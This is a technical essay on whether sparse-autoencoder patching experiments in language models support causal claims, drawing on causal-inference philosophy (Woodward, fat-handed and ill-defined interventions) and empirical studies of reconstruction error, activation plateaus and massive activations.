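The direction is learned in training, and the standard SAE losses don't depend on the later layers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder always reads f = h₁ + h₂ and that the decoder learns by least squares to reconstruct h from f. The best direction is then d = Cov(h, f)/Var(f), which divides the change between the coordinates according to how they vary in the training data. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and have equal variance, d = (0.5, 0.5), and turning the feature up by 20 raises the output by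 10. If they are still independent but h₁ has three times the variance of h₂, d = (0.75, 0.25), and the same edit to the same network raises the output by 25. Real SAEs learn many features together with the encoder, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a direction chosen for reconstruction can still differ from the one an experimenter would want for a causal test.

The problem can be undetectable in data collected without intervening. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of today's air temperature as a cause of tomorrow's. The temperature around a sensor and the average temperature of the region largely agree as long as nobody interferes. Heating the small volume of air around the sensor breaks the agreement and has a negligible effect on tomorrow's weather, whereas warming the region would have a significant one. In the network, suppose that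 h₁ = h₂ on every ordinary input. The output 2h₁ − h₂ is then exactly half of f in every unpatched run, so f predicts it perfectly. Those runs suggest that raising f by 20 would raise the output by 10, but an edit along (1, 0) raises it by 40.

### When setting a feature is well defined

Let f(h) be the value of a feature at activation h, and let F(h) be the output that the later layers produce from h on a given prompt. Setting the feature to v has a well-defined effect if F(h) is the same for every activation with f(h) = v. This holds for every v if F(h) = g(f(h)) for some function g. For example, if f = h₁ + h₂, the output 3h₁ + 3h₂ meets this condition because it equals 3f, so it rises by 60 whenever f rises by 20. The output 2h₁ − h₂ does not, because it can differ between activations that have the same value of f.

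Tyre pressure passes the test, at least approximately, because the ride depends on the pressure itself. Total cholesterol could pass too if biology were different. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that a medium total gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is the high part. Total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the model, which depends on HDL alone.

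So whether an intervention is well defined depends on the outcome. VanderWeele adds that a coarser outcome, such as whether blood pressure is above 130, can make the intervention less ambiguous. Similarly, several ways of activating the California feature might all make Sacramento Haiku's top answer, with probabilities ranging from 0.6 to 0.95. Across those edits, activating the feature would have a well-defined effect on the top answer but not on its probability.

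Taken literally, the test is too strict for a real language model. Two activations can have the same value for the California feature but lead to different outputs because one prompt asks for a capital and the other for a governor. A researcher therefore has to specify which activations count as edits of the original one and compare only those.

The other way to make an effect well defined is to state in the claim how the feature is set. "Raising f by 20 along (1, 0) raises the output by 40" is true and unambiguous, but it is a narrower claim because it doesn't cover edits along (0, 1).

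Researchers who study networks have a big advantage over epidemiologists here because they can write any vector into an activation and rerun the same prompt. They can therefore try several vectors that give the feature the same value and measure how far the outputs spread. A small spread may be tolerable. Dong makes this point about coarse variables in general, which are often simpler and more widely applicable than the fine-grained ones that would replace them. If the spread is as large as the effect, or includes both positive and negative effects, the feature is a poor choice of causal variable for that output.

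### Intervention kernels

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, include the way a variable is set in their formalism. They require the modeller to state how a detailed, low-level causal model corresponds to a simpler, high-level one. The modeller matches each high-level variable to the set of low-level variables it summarises, as total cholesterol summarises LDL and HDL, and gives a measurement function that computes the high-level value from the low-level ones, here by adding them. The modeller also gives an intervention kernel, which specifies a probability distribution over low-level settings for each value someone might give the high-level variable.

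For example, a kernel might define "raise the total by 20" as raising LDL by 20 with probability 1/3 and HDL by 20 with probability 2/3. In the table's units, each patient's risk then changes by +40 or −20, and the average change is 40/3 − 40/3 = 0. A kernel that always splits the increase equally between LDL and HDL changes every patient's risk by +10. Both results answer "what does raising the total by 20 do?", and a reader who knows the kernel can tell which version of the question the modeller asked.

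Rischel and Weichwald prefer a distribution over the ways of setting a variable to a list of them, because some ways are more likely than others. In principle, one could raise the temperature of a gas by giving a single molecule an extremely high speed, but air conditioners don't work that way. By the same reasoning, total cholesterol may be an adequate summary if doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, but it will be a worse one if they can prescribe any diet.

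The framework also puts a number on how much worse. It takes the high-level model's prediction for an intervention and compares it with the result of a longer route, which is to draw a low-level setting from the kernel, run the detailed model, and measure the high-level variables again. The error is the distance between the two resulting probability distributions, taken for whichever set of intervened variables and values makes it largest. (They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.)

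Rischel and Weichwald's definitions fit an SAE closely, though their paper doesn't discuss neural networks. The encoder is a measurement function because it computes feature values from an activation. The decoder supplies an intervention kernel that puts all its probability on one vector. For text-based edits with an NLA, the kernel would spread its probability over several vectors, since many sentences could express the same change and each would yield a different one.

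This view of an SAE also shows that its encoder and decoder may not match. Suppose the encoder reads h₁ + h₂, but the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.2). Turning the feature up by 20 adds (12, 4) to the activation, which raises the encoder's reading by only 16. So "raise the feature by 20" could mean raising the decoder's coefficient by 20 or raising the encoder's reading by 20, and these are different interventions. Rischel and Weichwald's error would detect the mismatch, because setting a variable in the high-level model gives it exactly the chosen value.

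### Whether the decoder removes the ambiguity

An obvious objection is that worries about versions of treatment don't apply to patching experiments. A diet is a vague instruction with uncertain effects on LDL and HDL, while a decoder specifies one exact vector. Anyone with the same network, prompt and SAE can repeat the edit and get the same result, apart from rounding.

The reply is correct for an edited-network claim. The intervention do(h ← h + 20d) fully satisfies VanderWeele's definition because the network's weights and the rest of the run fix the output distribution. If the output rises by 40, then adding 20d at this place on this prompt raises it by 40, and the intervention has no hidden versions.

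But a cholesterol trial can be just as exact. A carefully dosed drug leaves each patient with definite levels of LDL and HDL, and another team can repeat the trial with the same drug. The result is still the effect of that drug, and it is misleading only if someone reports it as the effect of total cholesterol. Similarly, reporting the effect of "adding 20d" as the effect of "activating the feature" requires evidence that other vectors with the same feature value would have had the same effect.

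The difference matters most for influence claims, which concern ordinary runs. In the two-coordinate example, suppose d = (1, 0), so turning the feature up by 20 raises the output by 40. On some ordinary prompt, the earlier layers might instead raise the feature by 20 by raising h₂, which lowers the output by 20. A researcher who used the patching result to explain this run would get both the size and the sign of the effect wrong.

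Defining the feature as the direction d would remove the ambiguity, because a change in h₂ would then not be a change in the feature. But the encoder responds equally to h₁ and h₂, so a high reading on an ordinary prompt would no longer show that the activation has moved along d, and the researcher would have to establish that separately. The claim would also be tied to one particular SAE, and another training run may produce different features. Pearl's view that do(feature = v) has a meaning independent of any method is not enough to resolve the problem either. It has such a meaning if the later layers respond to the feature's value in the same way however it was set, as a ride responds to tyre pressure, but the experiment was supposed to test whether they do.

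In the Dallas experiment, testing the general claim that changing the state from Texas to California changes the answer would require other versions of the edit. For instance, researchers could take the California features from a prompt about San Diego instead of Oakland, or vary the features' relative strengths, and check whether the probability of Sacramento changes by a similar amount each time.

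## Fat-handed interventions, where an edit changes other causes too

Even if every version of the California edit had the same effect on Haiku's answer, the edit might change something besides the state, and that other change might produce "Sacramento". The edit would then be fat-handed, meaning that it affects the outcome other than through the variable the experimenter wants to change. The standard examples come from medical trials. Patches add a complication because a feature is not separate from the activation that carries it, so nobody can change the feature alone.

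### Woodward's four conditions

James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* defines causation through interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed. For Woodward, a change to X counts as an intervention only if it meets four conditions, which Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) set out in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*.

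The table restates them for a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort as a treatment for depression. *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (Scheines, 2005) uses this trial as an example of an ideal intervention, provided that a coin flip alone determines whether each patient takes St John's wort or a placebo. Each row shows one way the intervention could fail to be ideal.

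| Condition | How the trial could break it |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the target | A packing mistake puts placebo in every bottle, so the coin flip has no effect on who takes St John's wort |
| It cuts off the target's other causes | Some patients in the placebo group like alternative medicine and buy St John's wort themselves |
| It affects the outcome only through the target | Patients know which group they are in, and those on St John's wort feel better because they expect to |
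| It is independent of the outcome's other causes | A doctor ignores the coin and gives St John's wort to the patients with the mildest depression |

If an intervention violates one of the conditions, a useless treatment can look effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a drug that has no effect of its own, but giving it to patients helps them recover through a placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even in an experiment.

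Whether an intervention meets the conditions also depends on the outcome being studied. An upset stomach caused by St John's wort, for example, violates the conditions in a depression trial only if it affects patients' mood.

### Fat-handed, soft and ill-defined

Scheines credits the term "fat-hand" to the philosopher Kevin Kelly. It refers to a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others because of a fat hand. According to Scheines, the causal inference fails if the intervention affects the outcome directly. If the intervention affects the outcome through another variable that researchers have measured, they can compare patients with the same value of that variable. In the St John's wort trial, they could ask patients how much they expect to improve, and compare those with equal expectations.

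Another remedy Dong mentions is to subtract the side effect, if its size is known from other data. Suppose the treatment group improves by 5 points more than the placebo group, and a separate study finds that expectation alone improves scores by 3 points. If the two effects simply add together, St John's wort accounts for the other 2 points.

An intervention is soft if it influences the target without cutting off the target's other causes, as when patients in the placebo group buy their own St John's wort. Scheines explains that in a linear system, researchers can still find the target's effect on the outcome by dividing the intervention's effect on the outcome by its effect on the target. For example, if assignment to the treatment group raises average intake by only half a dose and improves mood by 1 point, a full dose improves mood by 1/0.5 = 2 points.

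This calculation fails if the intervention is also fat-handed. Let α be the effect of the assignment on intake, β the effect of a dose on mood, and γ the effect of the assignment on mood through expectation. The assignment's total effect on mood is αβ + γ, and dividing by α gives β + γ/α. With α = 0.5, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the estimate is 3 points per dose instead of 2. The error, γ/α, grows as α shrinks, so the same side effect distorts the estimate more when the experimenter has less control over the target.

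Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. For instance, therapy that aims to reduce worry is fat-handed if it also improves sleep, and soft if the patient's job and family still affect how much the patient worries. Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about what causes what in an individual.

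Being ill-defined is a different fault from being fat-handed or soft, but one intervention can have all three. For example, a drug that lowers total cholesterol is an ill-defined intervention on the total because LDL and HDL affect heart disease differently. It is also fat-handed if it lowers blood pressure, and soft if patients' diets still affect their cholesterol.

Researchers can remove a side effect on blood pressure by holding blood pressure fixed, and they still learn about cholesterol. But if they hold LDL fixed, they are no longer intervening on total cholesterol, because only HDL can change. Dong makes this point about aggregate variables in general.

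### Wholes and their parts

LDL is part of total cholesterol, not a separate thing that the drug also affects. Woodward's 2003 conditions don't distinguish between these two cases, and Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the conditions fail as a result.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops and the tissue collapses. These events make up the folding, rather than causing it as the touch does. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for such parts, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if intervening on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Here, potassium-channel blockers seem to intervene on the part and touching the plant on the whole.

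Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that touching the plant isn't a valid intervention on the folding of its leaves. The leaves can't fold differently unless something in the cells also happens differently, so anything that causes the folding also causes a change in at least one part. The folding doesn't cause that change, because a whole doesn't cause its own parts. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that doesn't pass through the folding. This violates the condition that an intervention affects the outcome only through its target, since the target here is the folding and the outcome is what happens in the cells. The same argument applies to every other way of making the leaves fold, so all such interventions are fat-handed. It doesn't apply to interventions on the parts, because a part can change without changing the whole.

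Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) amended the conditions using supervenience. X supervenes on a set of variables if X can't change unless at least one of them changes, as the folding supervenes on events in the cells. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's statement of the new conditions, an intervention on X may affect the outcome through X or through a variable on which X supervenes. The intervention must still be independent of all the outcome's other causes, but the experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed the variables on which X supervenes.

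Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that an intervention on an upper-level variable should change its lower-level details to be consistent with the variable's new value, and that researchers shouldn't treat those details as confounders. If the intervention had to leave the details unchanged, upper-level variables could never cause anything.

Baumgartner and Gebharter think the amendment creates a new problem, because the whole and its parts now count as causes of each other. They would also require at least one possible intervention to change the cause strictly before the effect changes. Even then, a correlation between the folding and the cells is weak evidence that one consists of the other, since the touch might simply affect both.

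They therefore recommend trying to make the leaves fold without affecting the cells. If every method tried affects the cells, the best explanation is that the folding consists of what happens in them, although an untried method could still be an exception. Craver, Glennan and Povich respond to these criticisms in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Baumgartner and Casini report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new theory from Craver and his colleagues, matched interlevel experiments, is gaining ground in several fields.

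### A patch is surgical for the vector

The patch do(h ← h′) is a minimal intervention in Pearl's sense. The experimenter sets every number in h, so the earlier layers no longer affect it. The patch changes nothing else directly, so it can affect the output only through h. The experimenter also compares runs of the same prompt with and without the patch, so the output's other causes are identical up to the moment of the patch. Running the same prompt both ways also avoids Eronen's problem with groups and individuals.

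An error-preserving edit is a soft intervention, because the new vector still depends on what the earlier layers computed. This is not a problem here, since the experimenter knows exactly what the edit added.

A patch can be fat-handed as an intervention on something the vector carries, such as a California feature, but never as an intervention on the whole vector. The problem can therefore affect claims about influence and mechanism, which refer to the feature, but not edited-network claims, which refer only to the vector.

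A feature's value is a function of the activation h, so the feature supervenes on h, meaning it can't change unless h does. Every edit to a feature is therefore fat-handed under Woodward's 2003 conditions, because the edit also changes the numbers in h, which affect the output, and the feature is not an intermediate cause between h and the output. The amended conditions are too permissive if we apply them to the whole vector. They allow any route through h, so a patch that increased the California feature and scrambled the rest of the activation would still count as a clean intervention on California. A useful standard has to distinguish the changes in h that the feature edit requires from the other changes that come with it.

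### The two extra changes

An SAE makes this separation fairly easy to write down. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and leave out the constant b_dec, which cancels. The reconstruction is R(h) = Dz, so the original activation is h = Dz + e. A researcher edits the feature activations by δ and inserts D(z + δ). The activation then changes by

D(z + δ) − h = D(z + δ) − (Dz + e) = Dδ − e.

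In the earlier numerical example, h = (2, 1), R(h) = (1.8, 0.6) and the edited reconstruction is (0.6, 1.8). The edit is Dδ = (−1.2, 1.2), and the error is e = (0.2, 0.4). Patching in the edited reconstruction changes the activation by (−1.4, 0.8), which is Dδ − e.

The term −e deletes the reconstruction error. It doesn't depend on δ, so it doesn't shrink when the edit is small, and it can be large. If an SAE explains 65% of the variance, its typical (root-mean-square) error is √0.35, or about 0.59, times the typical distance of an activation from the mean. An edit to a single feature could easily be smaller than that. An error-preserving edit changes the activation by Dδ alone.

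The same algebra applies to a transcoder, with the MLP's output y in place of h. An NLA's decoder is nonlinear, so its edit is not a sum of feature directions, but inserting an edited reconstruction still changes the activation by R′(h) − R(h) − e.

The term Dδ can by itself change the readout of an unedited feature, because decoder directions overlap. Suppose features 1 and 2 have unit decoder directions d₁ and d₂, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. The linear readout of feature 2 is the dot product d₂·h, which measures how far the activation h extends along d₂. Adding 10d₁ to h raises this readout by d₂·(10d₁) = 10 × 0.3 = 3, even though the researcher edited only feature 1 and the decoder coefficient of feature 2 stayed the same.

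Some overlap between feature directions is unavoidable, because a space of 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, while an SAE may have millions of features. With a million features, the root-mean-square cosine between two directions is at least about 0.016. At that minimum, adding 10 along one direction typically shifts the readout of another by about 0.16. Features for related concepts probably overlap much more.

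Whether an edit to feature 1 also changes feature 2 depends on how one reads feature 2. Suppose the features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ ≈ (0.3, 0.95), and a researcher adds (10, 0) to the activation. A neuron in a later layer that reads the activation along d₂ then receives about 3 more than before. A neuron that reads along (0, 1) also responds strongly to d₂, but its input doesn't change.

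Running the SAE's encoder again after an edit can miss a shift that affects later layers. For example, if the encoder reads along d₂ but sets every value below 4 to zero, an edit that adds 3 along d₂ leaves the encoder's output at zero when the original reading was 0, but raises it by the full 3 when the original reading was 5.

### Second cause or part of the intended change

A shift in another feature matters only if later layers use that feature to compute the output being studied. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of readout 1 and by 3 for each unit of readout 2. Adding 10d₁ raises readout 1 by 10 and readout 2 by 3, so the output rises by 2 × 10 + 3 × 3 = 29, of which 9 comes from feature 2. If the output didn't depend on readout 2, it would rise by 20 despite the overlap.

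The shift also must not be an effect of the target. Turning up California may lead later layers to activate a "say Sacramento" feature, but that is a step on the route from California to the answer, so it doesn't make the edit fat-handed. The shift of 3 happens in the same vector and at the same moment as the change in feature 1, so by Baumgartner and Gebharter's condition about time, feature 1 did not cause it.

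Whether a simultaneous change counts as part of the intended intervention depends on the claim being tested. The Sacramento experiment suppresses Texas and activates California. If the claim is about which state the model's activations represent, both changes are part of the intervention, because replacing one state with another means removing the old one. If the claim is about the California feature alone, suppressing Texas is a second cause, and the researcher should test it separately.

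If the claim doesn't settle the matter, a researcher can look for an edit that changes one feature without the other, much as Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for a way to fold the leaves without affecting the cells. When d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.3, adding about 11.0d₁ − 3.3d₂ changes only feature 1. Readout 1 rises by 11.0 − 0.3 × 3.3, or about 10, while readout 2 changes by 0.3 × 11.0 − 3.3 = 0. The output now rises by 20 instead of 29. Since the two changes can be separated, feature 2 was a second cause of the original result. A drug trial doesn't allow such an exact edit, because nobody can set a patient's expectations to a precise value.

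Separating two features gets harder as their overlap grows. If the cosine between their readout directions is c, the shortest edit that raises readout 1 by 10 and leaves readout 2 unchanged has length 10/√(1 − c²). That is about 10.5 for a cosine of 0.3, but 71 for a cosine of 0.99. An edit that large may well do more damage than the overlap it corrects for. At a cosine of 1, the two readouts are the same variable, so no edit can change one without the other.

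A researcher also can't hold every other feature fixed. When there are far more features than dimensions, the directions of the other features normally span the whole space, meaning that every vector is a weighted sum of them. An edit leaves a feature's readout unchanged only if it is perpendicular to that feature's direction, and only an edit of zero is perpendicular to all of them. The readout of feature 1 can also be calculated from the other readouts, so it supervenes on them, and Woodward's amended conditions would permit a change in any of them. The researcher therefore has to choose which features to hold fixed, and the sensible candidates are those that affect the output and that the claim doesn't mention.

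There is also a good argument for leaving some overlap alone. If the earlier layers represent California by adding 10d₁, then the readout of feature 2 rises by 3 in ordinary runs too, and an edit that cancelled this rise would make the patched run less like an ordinary one. The correct result for the network itself activating the California feature is then 29, while 20 is the result for the narrower case where readout 1 changes and readout 2 is held fixed.

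But an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, so d₁ may not be the direction that the earlier layers write. Those layers may also cancel the shift in feature 2's readout by adjusting other features at the same time. A researcher can check this by comparing ordinary prompts that differ only in the state, such as the Dallas and Oakland prompts. If feature 1's readout is 10 higher on the Oakland prompt and feature 2's is about 3 higher, the shift is part of how the network normally represents the difference. If feature 2's readout is the same on both prompts, the patch has added a second cause.

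Deleting e, the part of the activation that the SAE misses, is much harder to defend in this way. When the prompt changes from Dallas to Oakland, the network produces another activation with its own error, rather than setting e to zero.

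## What inserting an unedited reconstruction does to a model

Inserting the unedited reconstruction, do(h ← R(h)), isolates the effect of deleting the error e. The output always changes somewhat. Since 2024, researchers have disputed how much change to expect from an error of a given size.

### Comparisons with random noise

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee inserted SAE reconstructions at every position in one layer and measured the KL divergence from the ordinary output. For comparison, Gurnee then inserted h plus random noise of length ‖e‖, which is as far from the original activation h as the reconstruction is. Reconstructions of the residual stream raised KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the noise did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

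Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to have too small a norm, but this did not account for it. Nor did compounding errors at neighbouring positions, since the reconstruction still raised KL more than twice as much as noise when Gurnee patched a single position. The damage varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much as a typical random vector and others doing far more.

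The main objection is that the noise was isotropic, or equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that GPT-2's activations, which have 768 dimensions, varied along only 77 of them, and that later layers used only those 77. About a tenth of isotropic noise's squared length would fall in those 77 dimensions. An SAE's error would lie almost entirely in them, because the constant b_dec can match any coordinate that never varies. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the SAE's error would raise KL about ten times as much as isotropic noise of the same length, even though nothing was wrong with the SAE except the size of its error.

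Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with fairer noise. In one baseline, the noise direction was the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. In the other, it was the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. Earlier work had used the difference between another activation and h itself, which partly subtracts h, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. Both kinds of matched noise raised KL by roughly as much as the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the covariance-matched noise and the reconstructions had nearly equal effects, but the comparison varied considerably between layers.

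At least on average in this small model, the reconstruction error is about as harmful as matched noise. But matched noise is itself harmful because it scrambles the activation in the directions where activations normally differ, so a reconstruction that does equal damage still changes the output.

Matching the covariance of real activations doesn't make artificial vectors behave like them either. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares real activations in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with artificial ones that have the same mean and covariance. Real activations generally got longer as they passed through a block of layers, while artificial ones often got shorter. In every model, at the layer that best separated the two, a randomly chosen real activation grew more than an artificial one at least 96% of the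 time.

### Activation plateaus

The damage also depends on how far the activation moves, but not proportionally. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region is called an activation plateau, and they found none when they started from an artificial activation. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes similar regions. These are absent in networks with random weights, and their boundaries are sharper in larger models and after more training.

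The usual explanation is that later layers correct errors. Feature directions overlap, so each active feature slightly shifts the readouts of others, and the model works better if later layers filter out small shifts. If they do, they should be more sensitive to a change along one true feature than to a change of the same length spread over several features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated activations towards one candidate feature, such as gender or wealth, then towards another, and then towards mixtures of the two. Each time, they recorded how far they could go before a late layer changed by a fixed amount. Measure each part of the change in units of how far it can go alone. A mixture with parts a and b then reaches the limit when

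|a|^p + |b|^p = 1.

If only the overall length mattered, p would be 2. The measured p was about 2.3 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, smaller but still above 2 for SAE decoder directions, and about 2 for random directions.

The difference is small for two features. At p = 2.3, each part of an even mixture is 2^(−1/2.3), or about 0.74. The whole change then has length 0.74√2, or about 1.05, so it can go 5% further than a change along one feature. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 features, the change could go 35% further. An error that drops one feature could therefore do more damage than an equally long error spread over many. This might be why Gurnee found some reconstructions that were much worse than noise, since an SAE keeps only a few features per token and drops the rest.

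The length of a reconstruction error can be an unreliable guide to its effect on the model's output. An end-to-end SAE, for example, is trained to minimise the KL divergence in the model's output, so it can leave a large error as long as later layers don't respond to it. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of such SAEs without changing their direction, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

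Activations assembled from SAE features have weaker plateaus than real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built one set by replacing each active feature in a real activation with another that was active about equally often, at the same strength. A second set also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and each of the others.

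In one test, the researchers moved from a real activation towards various targets in steps of 0.5 and noted where the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was at step 41 for real targets, 43 for the careful imitations, 50 for the simple ones and 52 for random vectors. As targets, the careful imitations gave almost the same result as real activations. But when the researchers started from each kind of activation and moved in a random direction, real activations had the flattest plateaus and the simple imitations had the weakest.

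Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is more than a "bag" of features, because it also matters which features occur together, how strong they are relative to each other, and what the angles between them are. Even the careful imitations reproduced only some of these relationships. In a separate check, SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference. These results are fairly encouraging for unedited reconstructions, which keep the original combination of features. However, a small KL for R(h) doesn't guarantee anything about R′(h), where the combination is new.

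### How much of the error is predictable

The error is far from random, so a researcher cannot expect its effects to largely cancel when averaged over many prompts. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to fit a linear function that predicts the error e from the activation h. On held-out activations, this function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A second linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

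The SAE therefore tends to miss the same kinds of content repeatedly. If it lacks a feature for "this prompt asks for a capital city", every patched prompt of that type loses the same information, and averaging over a thousand of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The loss could also differ between the two groups of prompts an experiment compares, and that difference would look like an effect of whatever distinguishes the groups.

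Larger SAEs reduce the linearly predictable part of the error, which Engels and colleagues think contains features that smaller SAEs haven't learned. But in the middle layers they studied most closely, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

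Leaving out the constant part of the error harms the model's predictions. When the researchers added just one part of the error back to the reconstruction, each part repaired the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. A more thorough search for the best features to activate, using the same decoder, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the constant part almost unchanged.

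### Massive activations

The fraction of variance explained can make an SAE look much better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, mostly at a few token positions. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the tested models lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

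An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so its score says little about anything else. If w is the share of variance along the first principal component, then

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w = 0.99888), and the SAE misses 33% of the rest. That is 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004 of the total variance, so the SAE still explains 99.96%.

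The table covers five models. The last two columns give the rise in each model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct next token), in nats.

| Model | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the first component | Rise in loss, standard SAE | Rise in loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
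| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 26% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The Gemma SAE is by far the worst of the five by total variance, and the Qwen SAE is by far the best. But the Gemma SAE does the least damage, and the Qwen SAE does more damage than three of the others. A rise of 0.1 nats in loss corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the geometric mean probability of the correct token. Across all nine models for which Delisle and Tan measured it, the standard SAEs lowered this probability by 8% to 21%. These SAEs are small, with only four features per activation dimension.

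The bypass in the last column is their proposed repair. They subtract the first principal component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. The SAE can then use its limited number of active features for other directions. On tokens with massive activations, the standard Qwen SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features for directions that partly align with the first component. The bypass reduces the damage by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

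Massive activations also make some features look more important than they are. Suppose an activation has a component of size a along the direction v. An SAE can rebuild it from two features with directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, each with strength a, because the u parts cancel. Removing the second feature leaves 0.5a along v and adds 0.87a along u, which was not in the original activation. When a is huge, the damage is too, so the feature appears vital. But u is arbitrary, and another training run may produce a different one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage have no match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

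This affects some publicly released SAEs more than others. In the typical Gemma Scope 2 SAE, the unexplained share outside the first component is 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. The ratio is close to 1 for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but about 99 for Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models. Leaving out the most extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers did in training, lowers its ratio to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers tested.

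### Why loss recovered can hide damage

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE)/(L_zero − L).

Here L is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

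Zeroing an activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised Pythia-6.9B's loss by 8 nats, the rise of 0.238 in the table would count as 97% recovered, even though the probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. The KL score in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) has the same weakness, because it divides the reconstruction's KL divergence by that of zeroing. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the raw KL and the raw rise in loss next to the percentage.

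Raw loss has a different weakness. It depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it misses changes in how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose the model gives Austin 0.5, Houston 0.4 and Dallas 0.1, and after the patch it gives Austin 0.5, Houston 0.1 and Dallas 0.4. If Austin is correct, the loss hasn't changed and loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.42.

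Changes in loss can also cancel across tokens. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at one position and rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at another, the average loss stays the same. KL is never negative, so it can't cancel this way. If we group all the wrong tokens together, the average KL in this example is about 0.14.

A reconstruction can even score well on loss and badly on KL divergence. The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lower the model's loss, yet their KL divergence from the original output is about 4.5 times that of a standard SAE with the same number of active features. The paper attributes this to its SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token. That could be useful in a prediction tool, but it is a problem in an experiment on the original model because it changes the model's output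 in a way the experimenter didn't intend.

The loss is poorly suited to patching experiments, which often look for a specific wrong answer. Sacramento is a wrong answer to the Dallas prompt, so the loss on that prompt would not show how much of the rise in Sacramento's probability came from the reconstruction alone. There is a reasonable case for using the loss in other settings, because a drop in the probability of the correct token probably reflects something the model had learned, while shifts among the wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

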